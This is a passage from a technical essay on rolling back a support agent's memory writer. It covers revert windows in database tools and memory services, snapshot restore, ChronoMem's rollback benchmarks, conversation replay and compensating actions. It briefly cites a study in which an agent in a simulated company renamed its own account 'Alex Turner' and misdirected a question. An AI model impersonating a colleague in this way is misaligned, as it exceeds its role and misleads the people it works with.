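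|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 21% | 59 |
| 2% | 55% | 149 |
| 1% | 74% | 299 |

At three minutes a record, 30 records take an hour and a half and 300 take 15 hours. A clean sample of 30 shows only that the fault rate is probably below about 10%. The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault, and one who misses one in five would need 373 records instead of 299. The sample should include at most one record per conversation, because four records from one bad conversation give less information than four from different ones.

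A fault in version B doesn't prove that it is worse than version A, which also makes mistakes. If 1% of version A's records and 2% of version B's were faulty, the team would need to review about 2,300 random records from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That would take 230 hours.

Comparing the two memory writers shortens the search. In the example of the rarer fault, 300 random records would contain about three false promises. The 31 refund conflicts could contain all 28 false promises, and a reviewer could read them in just over an hour and a half. But comparison can't reveal a mistake that both memory writers make, and two prompts for the same model may well lead to some of the same mistakes. So the team should also review a random sample of the records on which versions A and B agree.

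## Promoting the new version and keeping the old store usable

Suppose the reviewers find nothing serious in version B's records and the team promotes it. Version B then serves all 100,000 customers. At the *cut-over*, reads and writes move from the old store to the new one, which holds version B's memories. From then on, the old store, which version A would need after a rollback, falls behind by 2,000 conversations a day.

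Database engineers have the same problem whenever they swap a shadow table into place. The original table still exists after the swap, and it stays usable as long as the engineers can bring it up to date. The period during which they keep this possible is the *revert window*.

### How Vitess reverts a finished migration

Vitess' *Revertible migrations* describes a "lossless revert", which returns a table to its earlier schema but keeps the rows that users have added or changed since the migration. Vitess prepares for this when it swaps the tables. According to slides on the website of Percona, a database company, Vitess stops writes to the original table, applies the last outstanding changes to the new one, records its position in MySQL's binary log, and then renames the tables. Both tables hold the same data at the recorded position.

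The old table stays unchanged until someone requests a revert. Vitess then reads the log from the recorded position and applies every later change to the old table. If the table has 50 million rows and users have changed 10,000 of them since the swap, Vitess processes only those 10,000 changes. When the old table has caught up, Vitess swaps the two again. The revert is itself a migration, so a team can revert it too.

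In Vitess, a team can revert a migration for only 24 hours after it finishes, and only if no later migration on the same table has succeeded. Vitess' *Managed, Online Schema Changes* has a setting for how long Vitess keeps an old table. Its default is also 24 hours, and a team can raise it.

A revert can also fail because newer data doesn't fit the old table. For example, a column changed from int to bigint may now hold values too large for int. Or if a migration removes a rule against duplicate email addresses and two customers then register with the same one, Vitess can't put both rows into the old table. Vitess can't determine beforehand whether a revert will succeed, so the team may only find out during an incident.

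"Lossless" means only that the data survives. If the new program has been saving wrong prices for three hours, the revert copies the wrong prices into the old table. The method repairs a bad table structure, so it does not fix version B, whose fault is in the content of its records.

### Keeping the old table up to date all the time

PlanetScale's databases run on Vitess, but Guevara and Noach explain that PlanetScale starts copying new changes into the old table shortly after the swap, without waiting for someone to request a revert. When an engineer clicks the revert button, only the second swap remains, and PlanetScale's *Revert a migration without losing data* puts this at under a minute.

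In Guevara and Noach's example, a team drops the `title` column from a table of users and then reverts. The old titles come back, but a user who registered after the swap has no title because the program had nowhere to save one.

PlanetScale's *Deploy requests* sets the revert window at 30 minutes, after which the change is permanent. A revert can also leave the data inconsistent. Suppose a migration removes the rule that every order must belong to an existing customer, and the program then saves an order without one. The revert restores the rule but keeps the order that breaks it. Teams can't revert PlanetScale's faster kind of schema change, which alters the live table directly.

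Teams that move to a different database often need more time. Cockroach Labs' *Rollback Plan* compares four ways to return to the old database after a move to CockroachDB.

| Method | How it works | Speed of return | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failback replication | Software copies new changes from CockroachDB back to the old database | Fast if it is already running | The team must run the software or be ready to start it quickly |
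| Bidirectional replication | Software copies changes in both directions | Immediate | The team has two streams to monitor |
| Dual write | The program writes every change to both databases | Immediate | The program is more complicated |
| Manual reconciliation | Engineers correct the old database by hand | Slow | The team usually loses some data |

Failback replication can run indefinitely. Lord's *Zero downtime migrations at petabyte scale* describes a similar arrangement for moves to PlanetScale. At the cut-over, PlanetScale starts copying changes back to the old system, and the team can switch customers back and forth as often as needed.

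Teams have to prepare before the cut-over if they want to keep the old database usable. According to MongoDB's *Reverse Sync Direction*, a team must turn on the `reversible` setting when it starts the original copy. In Vitess's *SwitchTraffic*, the return stream to the old database is on by default, but a team that turns it off can't go back once writes have moved to the new database.

### Feeding the old store from conversations

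Google Cloud's *Configure cutover and fallback mechanisms*, a guide to moving to the Spanner database, says that reverse replication has to undo every transformation made during the migration. Code can rejoin a split name, but it can't turn version B's records into the ones version A would have written. Copying version B's records to the old store unchanged would copy the false promises too.

Version A's memory writer can avoid both problems by reading the conversations instead. It already does this for the 5,000 customers in the trial, and the team extends it to all customers at promotion.

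1. The team copies the base store, including the labelled records that version A's memory writer made from the trial conversations. This copy is the old store, and it holds what version A would have known without a trial.
2. In the live store, the software drops the labelled records and merges in the trial store.
3. New conversations go to version B. Conversations already under way finish on version A, and both stores receive their records.
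4. Version A's memory writer processes every new conversation and saves its records in the old store, which no agent reads.

If the team later withdraws version B, it sends customers back to version A and points version A at the old store. The software only has to wait until version A's memory writer has processed the last few conversations.

Step 4 adds 2,000 calls a day, one for each contact, which doubles the agent's memory-writing calls. The same precaution added only 5% during the trial. The extra storage matters less than the extra calls.

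After promotion, version A's memory writer should also start saving company-wide records from version B's conversations, since no agent reads the old store. Otherwise, restoring version A would leave the agent without anything it had learned about late couriers or kettles since the cut-over.

Keeping the old store also makes more of version B's writes reversible, so version B can now start making the merges, summaries and deletions that the team held back during the trial.

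The team could instead follow Vitess and update the old store only when it needs to. It would save the conversations, note where version A's memory writer stopped, and make no extra calls unless it withdrew version B. After two weeks, 28,000 conversations would be waiting. Processing them 20 at a time, at ten seconds each, would take almost four hours. If a returning customer got in touch before then, the software could serve her sooner by processing her own one or two conversations first.

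Updating the old store from saved conversations only when it is needed is much cheaper, but the conversations and version A's memory writer must still be available weeks later. Lord mentions that a database may purge old log entries before a migration has read them, which forces the engineers to start again from the beginning. A support team that deletes conversations after 30 days has a similar limit. The provider may also have withdrawn the model behind version A's memory writer. Writing to the old store continuously avoids these risks and lets the team keep comparing the two memory writers, so it is probably worth 2,000 calls a day for the first weeks. After that, the team can stop the calls but keep the old store and the conversations.

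### What the old store cannot recover

The old store has the same kind of gap as Savannah's missing title, because version A's memory writer still can't save details that version B never asked for.

As in the trial, the false promises that version B repeats to customers are a bigger problem, because version A's memory writer records those too. If false promises made up 1% of version B's records, rare enough for the audit to miss, version B would repeat one in about 34 conversations in the first week after the cut-over. The total would reach about 145 after two weeks and 740 after 31 days.

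The old store becomes less clean the longer version B stays in service. If the team keeps the same log of prompts as in the trial, it can find these conversations and correct the records after a revert.

Frequent releases increase the number of memory writers the team has to run. Suppose it promotes version C a week after version B. To be able to return to either earlier version, it has to run both of their memory writers, which takes 4,000 extra calls a day. With a release every week and a revert window of a month, it would be running four or five old writers. Vitess avoids this by reverting only the last migration on each table. The support team can reduce the extra calls by adding an old store only when a release changes the memory writer or the record format. Otherwise, the two versions can share a store.

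### How long to wait

A fault in a record does no harm until the agent reads the record, so the revert window has to be long enough for customers to return. Suppose c customers each have a probability p of making contact on any day. In n days they make cpn contacts, and c(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) of them make at least one. The number of return visits is the difference:

R = c(pn − 1 + (1 − p)ⁿ)

When pn is small, this is roughly cp²n²/2. Doubling the number of customers in a trial therefore doubles the return visits, and doubling the trial's length roughly quadruples them.

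| Customers served by version B | Days | Contacts | Return visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7 | 700 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 1,400 | 81 |
| 5,000 | 14 | 1,400 | 168 |
| 5,000 | 28 | 2,800 | 640 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 14,000 | 813 |
| 100,000 | 14 | 28,000 | 3,364 |
| 100,000 | 31 | 62,000 | 15,457 |

The last three rows start at the cut-over and leave out what version B did in the trial.

The seven-day trial tested 2,800 writes, but version B had only 41 visits in which it could read back what it had written. At the 10% fault rate, it would encounter a false promise on about 16 of those visits, or about 14 if some conversations produced more than one. At a 1% rate, it would do so on only one or two. Version B read version A's records throughout the trial, so the team learned far more about how it handles those than about how it handles its own.

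Some faults take even longer to appear. If version B misreads its own record in a second conversation and saves a worse one, the damage shows only in a third conversation. About one of the 5,000 customers would make contact three times in a week, compared with about 90 in a 28-day trial.

After the cut-over, version B gets as many return visits in two days as it had in the whole trial, so the team can find much rarer faults. If a fault affects one return visit in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 return visits for a 95% chance of it happening at least once. That takes 14 days with all customers, but would take nearly ten weeks in a 5% trial.

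But the team also has to hear about the problem. If only one affected customer in five complains, the team needs about 15,000 return visits, or 31 days. At 2,000 calls a day, that means 62,000 extra calls. The team should also allow a few more days to investigate, because a complaint on the last day is of little use if the old store is removed that night.

These figures unrealistically assume that every customer is equally likely to make contact on any day. Someone waiting for a refund will write again within days, so false promises should be found sooner than the formula predicts. A false note about an allergy may stay unread for a year if the customer buys one present every Christmas. Even if contact were equally likely every day, a record saved on the day of the cut-over would have only a 47% chance that its customer returns within 31 days, and it would take 114 days to reach 90%. Some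 faults will therefore be found after any practical window has closed, when the team may have no old store to return to.

### Revert windows in current products

Database products and memory products have very different revert windows.

| Product | What the team can go back to | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Vitess schema change | The old table, with all later changes that fit | 24 hours by default |
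| PlanetScale schema change | The old table, with all later changes that fit | 30 minutes |
| Move to PlanetScale, in Lord | The old database, with all later changes | Until the team completes the move |
| Move to CockroachDB, in Cockroach Labs | The old database, with all later changes | As long as the team runs failback replication |
| Anthropic's agent memory | Earlier text of each record | 30 days, and longer for recent versions of live records |
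| Google Cloud's Memory Bank | Earlier text of each record | 365 days by default, but 48 hours after the record's deletion |

Thirty minutes is enough for a team to notice that a dropped column has brought down a website. In that time the support agent handles about 42 contacts, and hardly any come from customers it has spoken to since the cut-over. A full day isn't much better. A team that copied its revert window from a database tool would close it before the first memory faults appeared.

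The memory services keep data for longer than the database tools do, but they save the earlier text of each record, while the database tools keep a complete old table and add the new data to it. Neither service's revision history adds newer facts to an old store, so the team itself has to run version A's memory writer.

A 31-day window is also a day longer than Anthropic's retention period. Anthropic advises teams that need a longer history to export the versions. Google's 365-day period would be long enough, but teams can shorten it or turn revisions off, so they should check the settings before the cut-over.

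### Deleting the old store

The support team can go back to version A without losing new facts until it deletes the old store. After that it can't go back, so the team should treat deletion as a separate decision from promotion.

With PlanetScale's tool for spreading a database over several machines, an engineer can reverse the move for as long as the tool copies changes back to the original tables. The final step deletes those tables, and nobody can cancel it. A "reverse cutover" button is still available, but it restores only the rules that direct queries, not the tables, to give engineers time to fix a program that still uses the old addresses. Similarly, redeploying version A after the team has deleted its store would not bring the store back.

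Databases also offer a stage between use and deletion. Vitess' *Table lifecycle* describes a "hold" stage, in which Vitess keeps a table's data intact but gives the table a new name that programs don't know. If a forgotten program still needs the table and fails, an engineer can restore the table by changing its name back. The new name includes the time when the hold ends.

The support team can do the same by blocking every program except version A's memory writer from the old store for a week. If a staff screen or a weekly report stops working, the team has found a reader it had missed. Anthropic's archive function is a poor substitute because it is permanent. It also makes the store read-only and stops new sessions from using it, so version A's memory writer could no longer update it.

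Before that, the team should rehearse returning to version A. It can send 5,000 customers back to version A for a day, which gives about 100 contacts, and check whether version A answers well from the old store. Version B's memory writer should also process those conversations, so that the live store is complete when the customers return to version B. The rehearsal would also show whether the team can still find version A's prompt, settings and model.

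Before anyone deletes the old store, the following should be true.

- Version B has had the number of return visits that the team chose before the cut-over, and someone has investigated every complaint that could involve memory.
- The team has compared the two stores within the last day. PlanetScale labels a comparison as stale after 24 hours, which is a sensible rule for an agent that handles 2,000 conversations a day.
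- The rehearsal succeeded, or the team has fixed what went wrong and repeated it.
- No program other than version A's memory writer has used the old store for a week.
- Version B has become the known good version, and a team member has redeployed it successfully from scratch. Until then, that label should stay on the prepared version A.
- The team has accepted that version B's merges, summaries and deletions are permanent.
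- The saved conversations and a sound memory writer will remain available, because the team will need them to repair any fault that appears later.

The team should also export the history of both stores, along with its own list of which agent version ran each session. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, the service does not keep a store's versions after someone deletes the store, so the team would lose the evidence of who wrote what.

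PlanetScale's window for reverting schema changes closes automatically, whereas Lord's migrations stay reversible until someone completes them. A support team needs a person to decide when to close the window, because the number of return visits matters more than the date. But the team should set a deadline for that decision, because each extra day takes another 2,000 calls, and until the window closes the team must also erase customers' data from the old store when asked.

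## Undoing a faulty version's writes after promotion

A team that has kept its old store up to date can point version A back at it. Suppose instead that a team promoted version B without auditing its records, kept no old store, and noticed the false refund promises after version B had been serving all 100,000 customers for three days.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | 2,000 × 3 | 6,000 |
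| Customers who made contact | 100,000 × (1 − 0.98³) | 5,881 |
| Records that version B wrote | 8,000 × 3 | 24,000 |
| Faulty records | 24,000 × 10% | 2,400 |
| Sound records | 24,000 − 2,400 | 21,600 |
| Older records that version B replaced | 2,000 × 3 | 6,000 |
| Return visits | 6,000 − 5,881 | 119 |
| Return visits in which version B read its own false promise | 119 × 40% | about 48 |

The last row assumes that no conversation produced more than one false promise, so four in ten produced one. The figures leave out the 2,800 trial records that the team merged at the cut-over, which it can treat the same way. They also assume that version B only added and overwrote records, because the team was still holding back merges, summaries and deletions.

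The team should put version A back at once, because version B writes 800 more faulty records every day. About 2% of the affected customers will then contact version A each day, so the team should start on the store within hours. Before changing any records, it should let version B's outstanding memory-writing jobs finish, or block them, and then copy the store. The copy preserves the evidence and lets the team change its mind later.

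It can then restore a snapshot, revert only version B's records, replay the conversations through version A's memory writer, or write corrections.

### Restoring a snapshot

A snapshot is a copy of a whole store as it stood at one moment. If the team took one just before merging the trial store, restoring it takes minutes and removes everything version B wrote, including faults nobody has noticed yet.

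Restoring the snapshot also removes the 21,600 good records and any corrections that staff made during the three days. It can bring back data that should be gone. If a customer asked the shop to erase her data on the second day, the snapshot still contains it, so the team needs to keep a list of erasures outside the store and reapply them after the restore.

Few teams will have a snapshot from exactly the right moment. If the latest one was taken 12 hours before the cut-over, restoring it discards another 4,000 records, all from version A. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) describes an e-mail system that let its operators undo their mistakes. The system took snapshots at intervals from ten minutes to a week and logged what users did. To return to a precise moment, it restored the nearest earlier snapshot and replayed the log up to that point. The support team can likewise restore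 its snapshot and run version A's memory writer on the conversations from the 12 hours before the cut-over.

Brown and Patterson's storage hardware destroyed every later snapshot when it restored an old one, so an operator who chose the wrong moment couldn't then restore a later one. Their software avoided this by saving a snapshot of the current state and then copying the old files over the live ones. With 10,000 users, this took almost ten minutes, compared with eight seconds for the hardware's restore. The extra time seems worthwhile if the team isn't certain when the trouble began.

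Restoring the whole store also affects the 94,119 customers who had no contact with version B in those three days. The agent has written nothing new about them, but the restore would erase any corrections staff have made to their records. A separate snapshot for each customer would avoid this.

### ChronoMem's snapshots and their test

ChronoMem, the system by Su and colleagues, keeps one such snapshot for every write. A pointer marks the snapshot that the agent reads. To roll back, ChronoMem moves the pointer to an older snapshot and deletes the later ones.

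It updates any separate search index afterwards, but that update isn't guaranteed to succeed. A team should check the index directly, because an outdated one could still return version B's records.

The copies take little space. A customer has about 22 records after a year, or 4.4 kB at 200 characters each, so 8,000 writes a day add about 35 MB.

ChronoMem can also choose a snapshot from a request in plain language, such as "go back to before the Paris trip". It stores a short description of what changed with each snapshot, then searches the descriptions both by keyword and by meaning. To combine the two ranked lists, it gives each snapshot a score:

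score = 1 / (k + rank by keyword) + 1 / (k + rank by meaning)

The constant k is usually 60, which gives a snapshot ranked second in both lists a score of about 0.0323, slightly more than one ranked first in one list and fourth in the other (0.0320). A separate model then reorders the best candidates.

Su and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks. LoCoMo consists of very long conversations spread over many sessions, and MemoryAgentBench feeds an agent information in small steps. In each test, the agent took in all the information. It then received a request to return to an earlier point, worded without dates or version numbers, and had to answer questions as if the later information had never arrived.

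The researchers compared ChronoMem with three simpler methods. The first gave the model only an instruction to go back and left its memory unchanged. The second gave it the same kind of instruction along with the whole history. The third searched the unrestored memory for relevant passages. The LoCoMo scores below are F1, which combines how much of the correct answer a model gives with how much of what it gives is correct. The MemoryAgentBench scores are accuracy on questions that require finding a stored fact.

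| Method | LoCoMo, Llama-3.1-8B | LoCoMo, Qwen2.5-7B | LoCoMo, Mistral-7B | MemoryAgentBench, Llama-3.1-8B | MemoryAgentBench, Qwen2.5-7B | MemoryAgentBench, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 2.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Instruction and whole history | 19.3% | 20.6% | 13.5% | 21.3% | 24.7% | 14.9% |
| Search without rollback | 28.9% | 27.1% | 19.4% | 35.5% | 34.2% | 31.0% |
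| ChronoMem | 36.1% | 38.5% | 31.3% | 53.8% | 55.1% | 44.6% |

The gap between 36.1% and 2.3% comes from a comparison with a bare instruction, which is a weak baseline. ChronoMem beat search without rollback by 7 to 12 points on LoCoMo and 14 to 21 on MemoryAgentBench. It also wrote better summaries of the earlier history, though the gains were smaller. With Llama on LoCoMo, its summaries scored 0.25 for word overlap with the reference, against 0.21 for the next best method.

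All three models are small, and larger ones may be better at ignoring what they're told to ignore. Even so, a team shouldn't expect to end the incident by adding "ignore anything saved since Tuesday" to version A's prompt.

Choosing the right snapshot was harder than restoring it. On LoCoMo, ChronoMem's first choice was correct for 20.5% of requests, and the correct snapshot was among its top five for 38.9%. For MemoryAgentBench, the paper's table gives 33.4% and 60.2%, but its text gives 39.4% and 65.2%. The wrong choices probably lowered the question-answering scores too. A team withdrawing version B doesn't have this problem, because it knows when the cut-over happened and can name the snapshot directly.

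ChronoMem deletes later snapshots when it rolls back, which is a bigger drawback for the support team. After a rollback, the 21,600 sound records would exist only in the copy the team made beforehand. ChronoMem also rolls back one user at a time, so the team would have to handle company-wide records separately. Su and colleagues leave branching histories to future work, and they haven't tested the system with many users writing and rolling back at once.

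### Reverting only version B's records

If each record names the version that wrote it, the team can remove the 18,000 records that version B added and put back the 6,000 texts that it replaced. During a canary trial this is far better than restoring a snapshot, because it keeps everything version A wrote. After a full promotion the advantage is smaller, because version B wrote nearly every agent record from the three days. The team loses the same 21,600 sound records as it would with a snapshot, but it keeps staff corrections, erasures and the records of conversations that version A was still finishing at the cut-over.

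Before restoring a record's older text, the team should check that the record still contains version B's text. If version B changed a record twice, the team has to undo the later change first, or the check will fail. Hiding the records version B added from the search is better than deleting them, because the team may want to recover the sound ones.

Neither of the two commercial memory services can restore a whole store to an earlier point in time in one step. Anthropic lists point-in-time recovery among the uses of its version history, but the team has to restore each record separately.

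| | Google Cloud's Memory Bank | Anthropic's memory stores | ChronoMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one rollback restores | One record | One record | One user's whole memory |
| How the team goes back | Names the record and the earlier revision | Fetches the old text and writes it back | Names a snapshot or describes it |
| How the team finds version B's writes | By labels that it attached itself | By the session named in each version | By the order and time of the snapshots |
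| How long the old text lasts | 365 days by default, but 48 hours after a record's deletion | At least 30 days, and longer for recent versions | Until a rollback to an earlier snapshot deletes it |

With Google's service, the team can avoid searching for the old revisions if it has logged the response to each request that generates memories. According to Google Cloud, each response includes the previous revision of every record the request updated or deleted. At ten requests a second, undoing 24,000 writes takes 40 minutes.

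Anthropic's history also helps separate the agent's writes from everyone else's, because it records whether each change came from an agent session, a person, an API key or a service account. A correction that a staff member made in the web console, for example, carries that person's identifier. But if someone has deleted the session that made a change, only the team's own list shows which agent version ran it.

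The retention periods run from the time a service saved a text, not from the time the agent replaced it, so a text's period can run out before the agent replaces it. Suppose a customer's preference for email has been in the store for 13 months, and version B replaced it yesterday. Under Google's default, the revision that held the old text expired a month ago. Anthropic's 30 days would also have run out, so the old text remains only if it is one of the recent versions that Anthropic always keeps, and Anthropic doesn't say how many. It is safest for the team's own software to save each old text before version B overwrites it.

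Google also lets a program turn off revisions, or shorten how long they are kept, for a single request. A team that checks only the service's general settings could miss this.

If someone has deleted a record, a restore script for Anthropic's service has to take the text from the second-newest version, because the newest version is empty. The script should also check the redaction date, because a redacted version has no text and the script may otherwise try to write back an empty record.

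### Replaying the conversations

After a snapshot restore or a full revert, the memory store is missing what 5,881 customers told the shop, but their conversations still exist. In a *replay*, the team runs those conversations through version A's memory writer, starting from the restored store. At ten seconds per call and 20 conversations at a time, the 6,000 calls take about 50 minutes.

Brown and Patterson's e-mail system, which uses a method they call "Rewind, Repair, Replay", is an early model for this. If an operator misconfigured a spam filter and lost a day's mail, they would rewind the whole system to before the mistake, correct the filter, and have the system process that mail again. Restoring a backup alone would not recover the mail.

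Brown and Patterson's log recorded what users wanted, such as "delete this message", rather than the resulting state of the disk. A program in front of the mail server logged each request before the server received it, so a faulty server couldn't corrupt the log. They contrast this with a commercial product that replayed logs from inside the mail server. If the server had wrongly rejected a message, those logs would almost certainly have no record of it.

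Saved conversations only partly meet this standard. The log contains the customer's messages unaltered, but the replies are version B's own output, including the false promises it repeated to returning customers. Those promises appear in about 48 conversations, which a person can read in under two and a half hours at three minutes each.

Brown and Patterson also decided not to replay certain requests. Suppose a user tried to create a folder with a forbidden name, saw an error and chose another name. If the repaired system allowed the first name, replaying the request would create a folder the user no longer wanted. For the same reason, the support team can rerun only the memory writer and can't have version A hold the conversations again. The customer's second message responded to version B's first reply, and nobody knows what she would have written to version A.

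A similar problem arises when a user acted on something that the replay changes. If someone deleted a message after reading it and the replay changes its text, the e-mail system cancels the deletion, tells the user and leaves the decision to them. With the support agent, a customer who believes a refund is coming may turn down a replacement kettle. Version A's memory writer would record "Declined a replacement", which is true, but she declined because of version B's mistake. Whoever reads the 48 conversations should mark such records so that the agent asks her again.

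Most changes need no explanation. Brown and Patterson's system told users only about changes to things they had already seen, since other differences were usually improvements. Most of version B's 2,400 false promises never reached a customer, so the team can remove those without telling customers. The shop owes more than a repaired store to the customers who did receive a false promise.

### Replaying only what the fault touched

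Brown and Patterson's system replayed everything, whereas later researchers tried to replay less. Its replay ran only 1.3 times as fast as 10,000 users had originally produced the work, so replaying three days of peak-load work would have taken about 55 hours.

*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system that repairs a computer after a break-in. Retro records which actions depended on which others, undoes the attacker's actions, and reruns only the legitimate actions they influenced. The recording lengthened running times by 35–127% and produced 4–150 GB of logs a day.

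Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications*, applied the idea to websites in a system called Warp. An administrator gives Warp a corrected program file and a past date, and Warp acts as if the correction had been in place since then. It reruns the past requests that used the file. If a request's result differs from the original, Warp rolls back the affected database rows and reruns whatever had read them. Otherwise, it leaves everything that followed from the request alone.

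Chandra and colleagues tested Warp on a wiki. In one attack, a script hidden in a wiki page altered other pages from the browsers of people who opened that page. In another, the attacker's site secretly logged victims in to the wiki under the attacker's account.

| Attack | Users | Page visits that Warp reran | Server time for the original work | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden script | 100 | 14 of 1,007 | 179 seconds | 17 seconds |
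| Hidden script | 5,000 | 32 of 50,007 | 8,842 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Secret login | 100 | 1,005 of 1,005 | 175 seconds | 1,645 seconds |

Repair is fast when little has to be replayed, but when the correction affected every page visit, it took more than nine times as long as the original work. *Automated intrusion recovery for web applications* (2013), a doctoral thesis on Warp and two related systems, likewise claims quick recovery only for attacks that affected few requests.

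Replacing version B's memory writer resembles the secret-login case, because the writer processed all 6,000 conversations. The team can replay fewer of them only if it knows which fault to look for. If false refund promises are the only fault, the team can replay the 2,400 conversations that produced them and keep the 14,400 records from the other 3,600.

Warp also builds its repaired database beside the live one, so users can carry on working during the repair, although in tests the site handled 24–30% fewer page visits per second. At the end, Warp briefly suspends the site, applies the last few requests and switches to the repaired database. The support team can build its repaired store in the same way. About 70 more customers will contact support during the 50-minute replay. Version A can answer them from the live store, with version B's added records hidden, and the software adds their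 conversations to the end of the replay.

### Why a replay through a language model is not exact

The Warp paper warns that a program with random elements has many possible repaired states, and that Warp produces only one of them. To keep the rerun close to the original run, Warp records every random number, date and session identifier the original program used and supplies the same values again.

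The support team can't copy this method, because the unpredictable part, the memory writer's output, is also what the team wants to replace. At the 3% rate in the invented comparison of version A with itself, two replays of the same 6,000 conversations would differ in about 720 records.

Warp's rule for stopping early fails for the same reason. It depends on a rerun giving an identical result, but a memory writer may state the same fact in new words. The team would have to compare facts rather than wording, as in the comparison of the two memory writers, and keep version B's record wherever the facts agree.

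Some differences come from the surroundings of the replay, and the team can prevent most of those.

- **Dates.** If a customer wrote "I'm away until Friday" and the replay runs the following Monday, the memory writer may save the wrong Friday. Brown and Patterson's log converted relative times to absolute ones when it recorded them. The support team should give the memory writer the date of each conversation.
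- **Order.** Suppose a customer gives her address on the first day and staff correct a typing error in it on the second. If the replay processes her conversation after the correction, the error returns. The software has to replay her conversations and the staff changes to her records in their original order. Different customers' conversations don't affect each other, so it can process those side by side, unless they lead to company-wide records.
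- **Names.** Message numbers in the e-mail system changed whenever a folder did, so Brown and Patterson gave every message a permanent identifier. If a staff screen links to one of version B's records, a replay breaks the link unless the new record takes over a fixed name, such as "customer 4711, refund status".

Other differences will remain. Version A's memory writer may leave out a shoe size that version B's recorded, or the provider may have changed the model since version A last ran. The rebuilt store is still one that version A could plausibly have written, which is usually good enough, because nobody needs the exact wording of records that version A never wrote. The team should still audit a sample of the store before switching to it, as it would for a new version.

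### Writing corrections forward

The team can also leave version B's work in place and correct only the false promises. This keeps all 21,600 sound records and the staff's changes. But it works only if the team knows what version B got wrong, whereas a snapshot restore also removes faults that nobody has found.

As in a trial, ordinary code can find the suspect records, which have the status `promised` but no matching refund in the payment system. These records include almost all of the 2,400 false promises and some real ones. Reading 2,400 conversations at three minutes each would take 120 hours.

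It takes less work to have version A's memory writer read the suspect conversations and report only the refund status. If it reports only `asked`, the software writes a correction that records the request without a promise. If it also reports `promised`, a person reads the conversation, because the promise may be real or version B may have repeated a false one. The memory writer's calls take about 20 minutes. A person can then check a random sample of 300 corrections in 15 hours, and if all are right, the error rate among the corrections is probably below 1%.

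If version B made the mistake equally often when adding and overwriting records, about 600 of the false promises will have replaced an older record. To correct these, the memory writer also needs the older text, or the correction will omit whatever version B erased.

Each faulty record also needs its replacement field filled in, so that the search leaves it out.

### Choosing a remedy

A team can combine the remedies. For the support agent, it makes sense to hide version B's refund records immediately so that version A stops repeating the promises while the team investigates. If the fault is confined to refunds, writing corrections is the better choice because it loses nothing. If version B also saved wrong addresses or delivery dates, a search may miss some faults, so replaying all 6,000 conversations is safer. The team can't replay them once the shop has deleted them or can no longer run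 version A's memory writer.

| Remedy | Sound records lost | What remains wrong in the store | Cost | Choose it when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot | All 21,600, and staff changes since the snapshot | Data that customers had asked the shop to erase, until the team erases it again | Minutes | The store is unusable, or nobody can tell which records are version B's |
| Revert version B's records | All 21,600 | Any replaced text that the service no longer keeps | 24,000 requests, about 40 minutes | The team needs a quick fix that spares staff changes |
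| Replay the conversations through version A | The facts that only version B's memory writer noted | Promises that version B repeated in about 48 conversations, until someone reads them | A restore or revert, then 6,000 calls (about 50 minutes), 2.4 hours of reading and an audit | Version B may have faults that nobody has found yet |
| Write corrections forward | None | Every fault that the team didn't search for | About 2,400 calls and 15 hours of checking, plus the conversations where version A also finds a promise | The fault is narrow and easy to search for |

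## Actions already taken because of faulty memories

All four remedies repair the memory store, but by then some customers have already had a conversation that relied on a false record. The earlier count of 48 such conversations in the three days after promotion assumed that no conversation produced more than one false promise. If each of a conversation's four records has a separate 10% chance of being false, 34% of conversations (1 − 0.9⁴) produce at least one false promise, and the count falls to about 41. The records from the trial add about 14, because some 240 trial customers had a false promise on file and about 6% of them made contact in those three days. In total, about 55 of version B's conversations involved a false record.

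Suppose version B could pay refunds itself. In 20 of the 55 conversations it paid £40, and in the other 35 it only told the customer that the money was coming.

### What a perfect restore leaves untouched

Even if the team restores every memory record, the shop is still £800 short and 20 customers still have a confirmation e-mail. The order system has marked 20 orders as refunded and passed this on to the warehouse, which keeps its own database. One customer has bought a new kettle because she expected the money, and a member of staff who saw "refunded" on the screen has told another customer that the matter is closed.

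For these customers too, a correction works better than an exact restore. After an exact restore, version A would tell a customer that nobody had promised her a refund, even though she has the e-mail. The correction could read "Told in error on Tuesday that a refund was on its way."

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and estimated that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

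One example comes from a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner a question through the company chat. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent would not have changed the account's name back.

The proportions may be quite different for a support agent, because in 88 of the 95 runs the agents were answering benchmark questions, which seldom changes anything outside the agent. A language model did the classification.

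### Offsetting an action that nobody can erase

Database researchers faced a related problem with jobs that take hours, because such a job holds on to data that shorter jobs need and makes them wait. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting the long job into a sequence of small transactions, called a *saga*, and letting other jobs run in between. The database guarantees that either every transaction in the saga finishes or compensating transactions make up for the ones that did.

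A *compensating action* is a new action that offsets the effect of an earlier one that cannot be erased. If a saga consists of steps T₁ to Tₙ and fails after step j, the full sequence is

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

where C₁ compensates for T₁, and so on. The compensating actions run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one.

When the customer with the cracked kettle came back, version B found the false promise and took four steps.

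| Step | What version B did | Compensating action | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paid £40 to her card | Ask her to pay it back | Two entries on her bank statement, and her annoyance |
| 2 | Marked the order as refunded, so the warehouse released the replacement kettle it had set aside | Reopen the order and reserve another kettle | Nothing, unless someone else has bought the last one |
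| 3 | E-mailed her a confirmation | E-mail her a correction | She has read both |
| 4 | Closed the task of the colleague who was looking into it | Reopen the task | The days lost |

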